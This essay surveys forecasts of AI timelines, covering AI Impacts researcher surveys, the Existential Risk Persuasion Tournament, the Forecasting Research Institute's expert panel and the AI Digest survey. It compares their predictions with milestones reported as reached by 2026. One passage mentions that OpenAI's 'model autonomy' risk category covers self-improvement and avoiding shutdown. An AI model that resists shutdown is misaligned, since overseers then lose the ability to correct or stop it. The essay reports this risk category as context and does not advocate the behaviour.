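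In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace points out that a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% was normal for mailings to more than 20,000 people. Grace also reports that women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%.

The shortfall from Asia affects the combined date, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and weighting their answers as half of the total would make the combined date roughly one year earlier.

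It is harder to rule out that researchers' opinions directly affected whether they responded. In 2024, people who declined could click a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly because they disapproved of what such research might lead to. AI Impacts' strongest check concerns the risk of human extinction. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which is reassuring about who took part but doesn't directly test the dates. Non-response could plausibly have moved the HLMI median by a few years, much less than the decades by which the wording of the questions moves it.

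### From three answers to one date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Among respondents who gave a number of years for each probability, the median answer was 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Counted from 2023, these medians correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2073.

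Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Its density t years from the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. For this respondent, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fit well. The cumulative probability reaches 10% after five years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, which matches the respondent's answers except for the last, where it is off by three years. The curve also implies probabilities that the respondent never gave, such as 5% by late 2026 and 24% by 2033.

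Two more respondents illustrate the averaging. One answered 2, 7 and 15 years, and the other answered 20, 50 and 100 years. These are the answers 15% of the way in from either end of the range. Their curves are at about 69% and 2% in 2033, and averaging these with the first respondent's 24% gives 32%. Averaging all respondents' curves in this way for every year produces the combined curve.

Averaging the years instead would not work because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and a few such answers are enough to distort the mean. The mean answer for the number of years until a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 457,000.

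Adamczewski checked how much the result depends on these choices. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were very bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass exactly through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

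Taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean had a larger effect. In the example above, the median for 2033 is 24% instead of 32%, because the one very early forecast no longer pulls the figure up. In later years the median is higher than the mean, because the few people who think HLMI may take centuries no longer pull the figure down. The combined curve is therefore steeper, but it still crosses 50% at around the same time. Adamczewski used the median, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

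The 50% date for HLMI does not depend much on the statistics, but it hides a great deal of disagreement. The narrow band around the combined curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that machines could do all of them by 2048. Respondents seem not to know how far apart they are, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

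### Two questions, seventy years apart

The surveys from 2016 to 2023 gave these median forecasts:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

According to the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally meant "task" to include a whole occupation, as one complicated task. Under that definition, a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether the researchers really expected people to have machines that are better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations".

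Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may have found full automation harder to imagine after thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate. They may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work.

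Respondents may also have been forecasting when employers would replace all workers, although they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review, writing that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents who read the question in a hurry could well have done the same.

Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). The AI researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be among the hardest to automate.

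The estimates also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half of the sample named years, and their combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040). The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates (10, 20 and 40 years away), and their combined answers put the same chance at 34 years (2057). The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The raw answers differ even more for later dates. When asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median respondent said 50%, but when asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance, the median answer was 50. Part of the reason may be that people asked to name a year for 90% have to accept that HLMI will almost certainly arrive, and tend to pick a year they can imagine, while people asked for a probability can simply answer 50%. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version of the question is more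 accurate, and give both equal weight.

Answers to another of their questions slightly support the HLMI dates. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Assuming each area continued at the same pace, the median time remaining was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation, though human-level performance in one area of AI is a lower bar than either.

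Adamczewski would treat the two questions as versions of one question and pool the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling at least stops people from choosing the date they prefer. Of 20 publications he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. But 2073 is not a better forecast of autonomous planning, because it combines answers to a question that is too demanding with answers to one that respondents may have misread.

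A separate survey in 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress*, shows how much researchers' forecasts can change in three years. Its new respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But the survey also went back to people who had answered in 2016, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

### Milestones close to autonomous planning

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. Each respondent was asked about four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. In the combined forecast, 33 of the tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Several of these, such as reading text aloud, involve little planning, but two describe an AI that is given a goal and does the rest of the work itself.

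The combined forecast gave each of two tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. One is building a payment website from specifications. The AI has to choose the software, design a database, connect the site to a payment provider, test it, and fix what breaks. This is ordinary work for a web developer and might take a few days. The other task is to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without human help. The AI has to prepare data, write and run the training code, and check that the result is better than the original.

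AI has reached both, probably a year or two before that date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that the leading companies are close to handing all execution of AI research and development to AI. AI writes most of their research code, generates and filters training data, and supplies the feedback signal for further training. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

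None of this directly tests the two milestones, because a company's engineers may still be telling the AI what to do next. But the milestones require only that a top laboratory could get an AI to do the task within a year. Building a small payment site is also not a much longer job than 12 hours, METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. It would be odd if a laboratory whose models do most of its programming could not get one to build such a site.

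For two other tasks that would require planning over longer periods, the combined forecast gave AI even odds of replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, or by around 2035, and of researching and writing one within 19 years, or by around 2042. Both dates now look late. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and replicating a paper is largely a series of such tasks. Whether AI has already written a "high-quality" paper by itself depends on who judges the quality and how much help is allowed, and neither is settled.

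Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than forecast. In 2016 the respondents gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, but robots were still far from able to do so by then. In 2023 the forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new house was 17 years, or around 2040, and nothing yet suggests that it will happen sooner.

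| Milestone | Survey | Year of even odds | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry at a shop employee's speed | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by 2023, about three years early |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Reached, somewhat early |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2023 | By 2028 | Reached, somewhat early |
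| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2023 | By 2033 | Reached, several years early |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2023 | About 2035 | Unsettled |
| Install wiring in a new house | 2023 | About 2040 | Not reached |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2023 | About 2042 | Unsettled |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2023 | About 2045 | Reached, about 19 years early |
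| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | About 2050 | Reached, about 24 years early |

Earlier scoring made the forecasts look more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT appeared, compared the median dates for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with events and concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right" overall. That was a fair reading then, although the article warned that such scoring is hard and subjective. The largest errors were in forecasts whose dates were still decades away, so they became visible only when AI reached those milestones early.

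Researchers' forecasts had also moved in the wrong direction on many tasks. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. This is partly because the method fits a gamma distribution, which gives no probability to the time before the survey. A task that AI can already do therefore still gets a future date, and that date moves later with each new survey. Grace and colleagues kept every old task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. An easy milestone that AI seems to have reached "early" may therefore have been feasible before anyone answered the question.

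### The mathematics forecasts

The method can't explain what happened in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize problems, had the longest forecast of all 39 tasks, at 27 years. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem or produced a publishable theorem. They were, if anything, slightly more cautious in the December 2024 survey, for which Todd reports a median of about 2054.

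The first solution came 21 months after that survey, when OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians had considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. By then AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so it had also reached the milestone for publishable theorems.

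The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years and waited less than two. A gamma curve with the same shape as in the worked example, stretched to reach 50% at thirty years, puts the chance of the event happening within two years at roughly 1% to 2%. The survey's combined curve would probably give a higher chance, since a few respondents with very early dates can raise an average, but the forecast was still a serious miss.

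Other forecasters did better, but still not well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve it by 2040.

How much this should change the other dates depends on why the researchers were wrong. If they underrated AI progress in general, their dates for HLMI and for writing research papers are probably too late as well. They may instead have misjudged mathematics in particular. Proving a theorem fits the definition of autonomous planning in a narrow way, because a person states the theorem and the machine finds the long series of steps that proves it. But a computer can check every step, failed attempts do little harm, so the machine can try thousands of approaches, and the theorem stays the same while it works. Someone organising a conference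 can't check every step this way or book many venues to compare them.

The laundry forecast also counts against moving every date earlier. If every error had the same cause, robots should have reached their milestones early too. The evidence supports much earlier dates for work on a computer, especially where results are easy to check, and roughly unchanged dates for physical work. Because HLMI requires both kinds of work, the mathematics result is better evidence of when AI will plan on its own in software and research than of when HLMI will arrive.

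### Scaling and the automation of AI research

Some surveys of researchers cover the route to AGI rather than its date. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

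The question behind that figure was about the method, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years, because they expect somebody to have a new idea by then. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: training on more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), giving models more time to reason, and building better software around them to make agents. Even if respondents who took scaling to mean only the first of these were right to doubt it, we could infer little from that about the pace of progress. The answers also don't settle whether scaling is enough for autonomous planning, because AGI may need abilities that an agent organising a conference doesn't.

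In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed widely about timing but largely agreed on the order of events. They expected AI tools to speed up everyone's programming at first, with people still checking the work. One participant imagined a tool like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that would add "5x" to their coding speed. Later, AI would handle parts of a research project by itself while people still set the overall direction, and eventually it would run complete research cycles.

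By November 2026 the leading companies had gone well beyond faster programming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its work is at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures describe who does the work, but autonomous planning also depends on who decides what work to do. An agent might spend a week carrying out a plan that a researcher made in an hour. In the participants' last stage, AI runs the whole cycle, so it would have to choose the experiments and notice when a line of research is not worth continuing.

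In the large surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. If this argument is right, forecasts that assume today's pace will give dates that are too late for anything that comes after AI research is automated. But the same respondents gave a median chance of only 20% that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

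Many interviewees also expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. A system that plans on its own could then exist for some time before outside researchers could test it. This would matter little for the AI Impacts milestones, but forecasts that depend on a product being on sale would resolve later.

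## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts sends its surveys to thousands of researchers, most of whom answer a few questions once and never learn how accurate they were. A forecasting panel has fewer members, who explain their reasoning, answer some of the same questions again months later, and get a score once the outcome is known. A panel can also include superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Readers can then compare the forecasts of AI experts with those of people who have been good at forecasting in general.

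The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament and in a monthly panel that began in June 2025. Most of the questions are about AGI or benchmark scores. The question closest to autonomous planning is when AI will reliably complete software tasks that take a person a full working day.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, along with many nearer-term events. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so one of the two sources has probably swapped the groups. Only a minority of the experts worked on AI.

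Over four stages, the participants revised their forecasts and reasons in teams with other forecasters. The organisers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, hence the "persuasion" in the name. For events too distant to score in time to pay anyone, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

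Two of the questions were about general AI. One asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a judge trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Only the game involves a long series of actions towards a goal, so the question corresponds only loosely to autonomous planning. The other asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would say by a given year that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers also asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

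| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 90% range | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

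The superforecasters' estimates were all more cautious than the AI experts'. The AI experts' figures deserve little weight, because only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the question about Bostrom. After discussion during the tournament, the spread of dates for advanced AI had shrunk by 38% among superforecasters but grown by 35% among AI experts. In a group of nine, though, one person's change of mind could account for that growth.

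The last line of the table is hard to reconcile with the ones above it. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Hadshar concludes that people gave later dates when asked about AGI directly. Full substitution for human labour is also a demanding definition. The two groups of superforecasters were not the same either. About 30 answered the question about Bostrom and 78 answered the later survey, so people with less interest in AI may have lowered the later figure.

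Some of the answers were inconsistent. In the later survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the median for 2100 could be lower only if at least some superforecasters contradicted themselves. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions a few months ahead, but this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on their exact figures for the distant future.

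### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises the scores. Four of the questions were about AI. One was about when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the others were about how well it would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

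| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the Olympiad question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

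The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own field more than insight, since AI happened to progress quickly.

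The institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the extended trend. The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the tournament gives no reason to prefer a panel's judgement to a trend line.

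It also did not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. The institute had hoped that people who did well on short-term questions would agree about the long-term ones, but accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

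The institute's current project, LEAP, sends its members five or six questions a month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the 339 experts who took part in the first three rounds, or "waves": 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people a government would be likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

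Experts earn $2,000 for completing a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy. The superforecasters seem to work harder, since their median time on a survey was 90 minutes, compared with 44 for the experts.

For many questions each person gives three numbers, a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and the scoring rule weights errors differently for each. Suppose a panellist's 25th percentile for a benchmark score is 40%. If the true score is 60%, she is 20 points too low, and the rule multiplies that by 0.25 for a penalty of 5. If the true score is 20%, she is 20 points too high, and the rule multiplies that by 0.75 for a penalty of 15. Because an overestimate carries three times the penalty of an equally large underestimate, she does best to give the figure she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. The weights are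 reversed for the 75th percentile and equal for the median. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards people for reporting what they believe.

Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists joined, a lower share than the 15% who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2023. Of those who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting by employer and affiliation can't correct for other differences between the experts who joined and those who didn't.

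Forecasts varied surprisingly little between professions. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These results don't support the common idea that economists are sceptical and industry staff enthusiastic. Experts within each profession disagree a lot. Across all the questions, about half of the spread came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

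In the first three waves, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. One of the widest gaps was over robotaxis, a very narrow case of autonomous planning in which the passenger names a destination and the car does the rest. The median expert expected robotaxis to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

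### AGI and day-long tasks in the 2026 forecasts

The panel answered its most useful questions for present purposes in Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute used the definition of AGI quoted earlier, with its 90th-percentile professional and its cap on cost. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The longer version is presumably what the panellists saw.)

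The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only if it does. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 under the same condition, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

In 2022 the superforecasters' date for AGI had been 14 years later than the experts', and now it was three years earlier. The definitions of AGI differ, so the gap between 2060 and 2047 doesn't measure how far the superforecasters changed their minds. There is better evidence that they have been revising their views faster than the experts. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and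 the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed.

The wave's best question on autonomous planning is when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. A person sets each task, and the agent must then do a day's work without help. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are about twenty years earlier than the same people's dates for AGI, presumably mostly because AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation.

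The experts forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which is above the public's forecast.

The experts' two answers imply an oddly sharp slowdown. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. For it to take until 2030, growth would have to slow to about one doubling every three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a gentler slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months.

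Two possibilities could justify a later date. Longer tasks may be harder in ways that shorter ones are not, and METR could run short of tasks long enough to show that a model has reached eight hours. But the medians alone don't explain why progress would slow so sharply. In the first wave, one panellist wrote that if METR's trend held, AI would by 2030 be doing software tasks that take humans weeks or months.

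The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports an earlier wave of forecasts, made in late 2025, of when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median forecast was 2032 among experts, 2031 among the public and 2033 among superforecasters. Such a company would probably have to leave most of its planning to machines, although investors can also value a company that small very highly for its idea and its staff.

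### Settled questions

The institute plans to score LEAP's members as their questions resolve. For now, readers have to piece the results together from its announcements and the review by Todd, who is on the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, top score | Experts 75%, public 50%, by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), top score | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
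| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040; other groups similar | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

All of these forecasts now look too low. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The table supports this for the public but offers little evidence of it for superforecasters, whose odds on the Millennium problems were close to the experts' and whose time horizon forecast was slightly higher.

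Counting results this early makes forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low at any time but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Questions whose date has passed are a fairer test, but there are fewer of them. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%, so that forecast was also too low, but only slightly.

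The programming result is also less reliable because, as a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. Each problem solved therefore adds almost seven percentage points to a model's score. The experts' forecast for 2026 equals about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed, for a score of 33%.

The panellists' written reasons on the Millennium problems are more informative than their odds. Those who thought a solution likely often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. AI seems to have solved that problem, though the system was OpenAI's. Those who thought a solution unlikely often argued that language models could not produce the new concepts such a proof would need. They will have been wrong if the solution passes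 formal validation. Others considered 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible, however good the mathematics, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. The 10% therefore partly reflects expectations about when the committee would award the prize.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

In its first wave, the institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and manages business operations over several days. In the rapid one, it can run a company as well as a very good chief executive. These scenarios describe autonomous planning at three different lengths, and do so better than most definitions of AGI. The institute first reported that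 the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the slow scenario was already extremely fast and that respondents could not choose stagnation. These options may have led people to think of rapid progress as normal. Wording can have large effects. When the institute asked the public in an earlier study how likely human extinction was by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and were shown examples of other rare events.

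One of the white paper's authors replied that panellists had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. On software, later evidence supports the reply. If freelance jobs resemble METR's tasks, AI could do half of the eight-hour ones by February 2026. The household robots in the same scenario, which load dishwashers and make coffee, support the critic better. But a question's range of options can be badly chosen even if the outcome later falls within it, and without a second version of the question, we can't tell how much the options affected the answers.

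The other objection concerns what the 23% means. The institute had not asked how likely each scenario was. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the share that a panellist should expect to choose "rapid" is

p × (share choosing it if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share choosing it if progress is not).

If every panellist would recognise rapid progress and none would report it when it hadn't happened, the expected share answering "rapid" equals p, the probability of rapid progress. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose 80% of the panel would answer "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20% would if it weren't. An expected share of 23% then implies a probability of only 5%. If those figures were 60% and zero, the same expected share would imply 38%.

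The Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report by December 2, 2025, after the blogger titotal also raised the point. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's later opinion, but it doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked for a real probability, namely that more than half of the panel would agree. However, experts could argue for years about whether a system truly outperforms professionals in every occupation, so a majority might agree only long after the system had reached that level. The eight-hour question depends on a measurement instead, which is another reason to prefer it.

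The next two waves added no new dates. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both from the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists assumed the slow or rapid scenario and forecast its consequences. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. People who expect this will give very late dates for any milestone defined by explosive growth, as the superforecasters did in 2022, even if they expect machines to plan for themselves soon.

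## Open forecasting surveys and prediction platforms

Anyone can answer an open survey or join a prediction platform, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute picks its panellists. Open forecasts are cheap to collect and quick to change, and they mostly come from people who already follow AI.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. It recruited 421 respondents through its newsletter and on X. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found the respondents fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys.

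Five questions were about benchmark scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve the code for open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Solve professional cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
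| OSWorld | Do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Answer very hard mathematics questions | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert.)

In all five benchmarks, a person sets the task and the AI finds the steps. Cybench matches autonomous planning most explicitly, because the survey used its "unguided" setting, in which nobody tells the AI which subtasks to complete. But the tasks are well defined and mostly short, so high scores are weak evidence about whether an AI could plan a conference or a month of research.

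The forecasts were good, especially compared with those in the 2022 tournament, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model good at its puzzles might also be good at real attacks.

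Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy" from low to medium under its 2023 safety framework. That category covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, which go well beyond carrying out a plan for somebody else. The median respondent gave it a 65% chance, and it happened. Respondents also gave a 60% chance to a similar rise for cybersecurity and 30% to one for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and both happened. The Brier score for the three forecasts together is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

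The largest forecasting error was for revenue: respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when about $6.4 billion would have been right. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

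Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly underconfident. For revenue, only 58% contained it.

Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group had forecast higher benchmark scores, but not more accurately. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the second group, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time.

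Forecasting benchmark scores well for one year is no reason to trust someone's date for HLMI. People who agree about next year's scores can interpret them differently and give HLMI dates that are decades apart. The test was also weak because it covered only one year and five benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together. The AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, which will add a second year of results once the outcomes are known.

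### How a platform arrives at one probability

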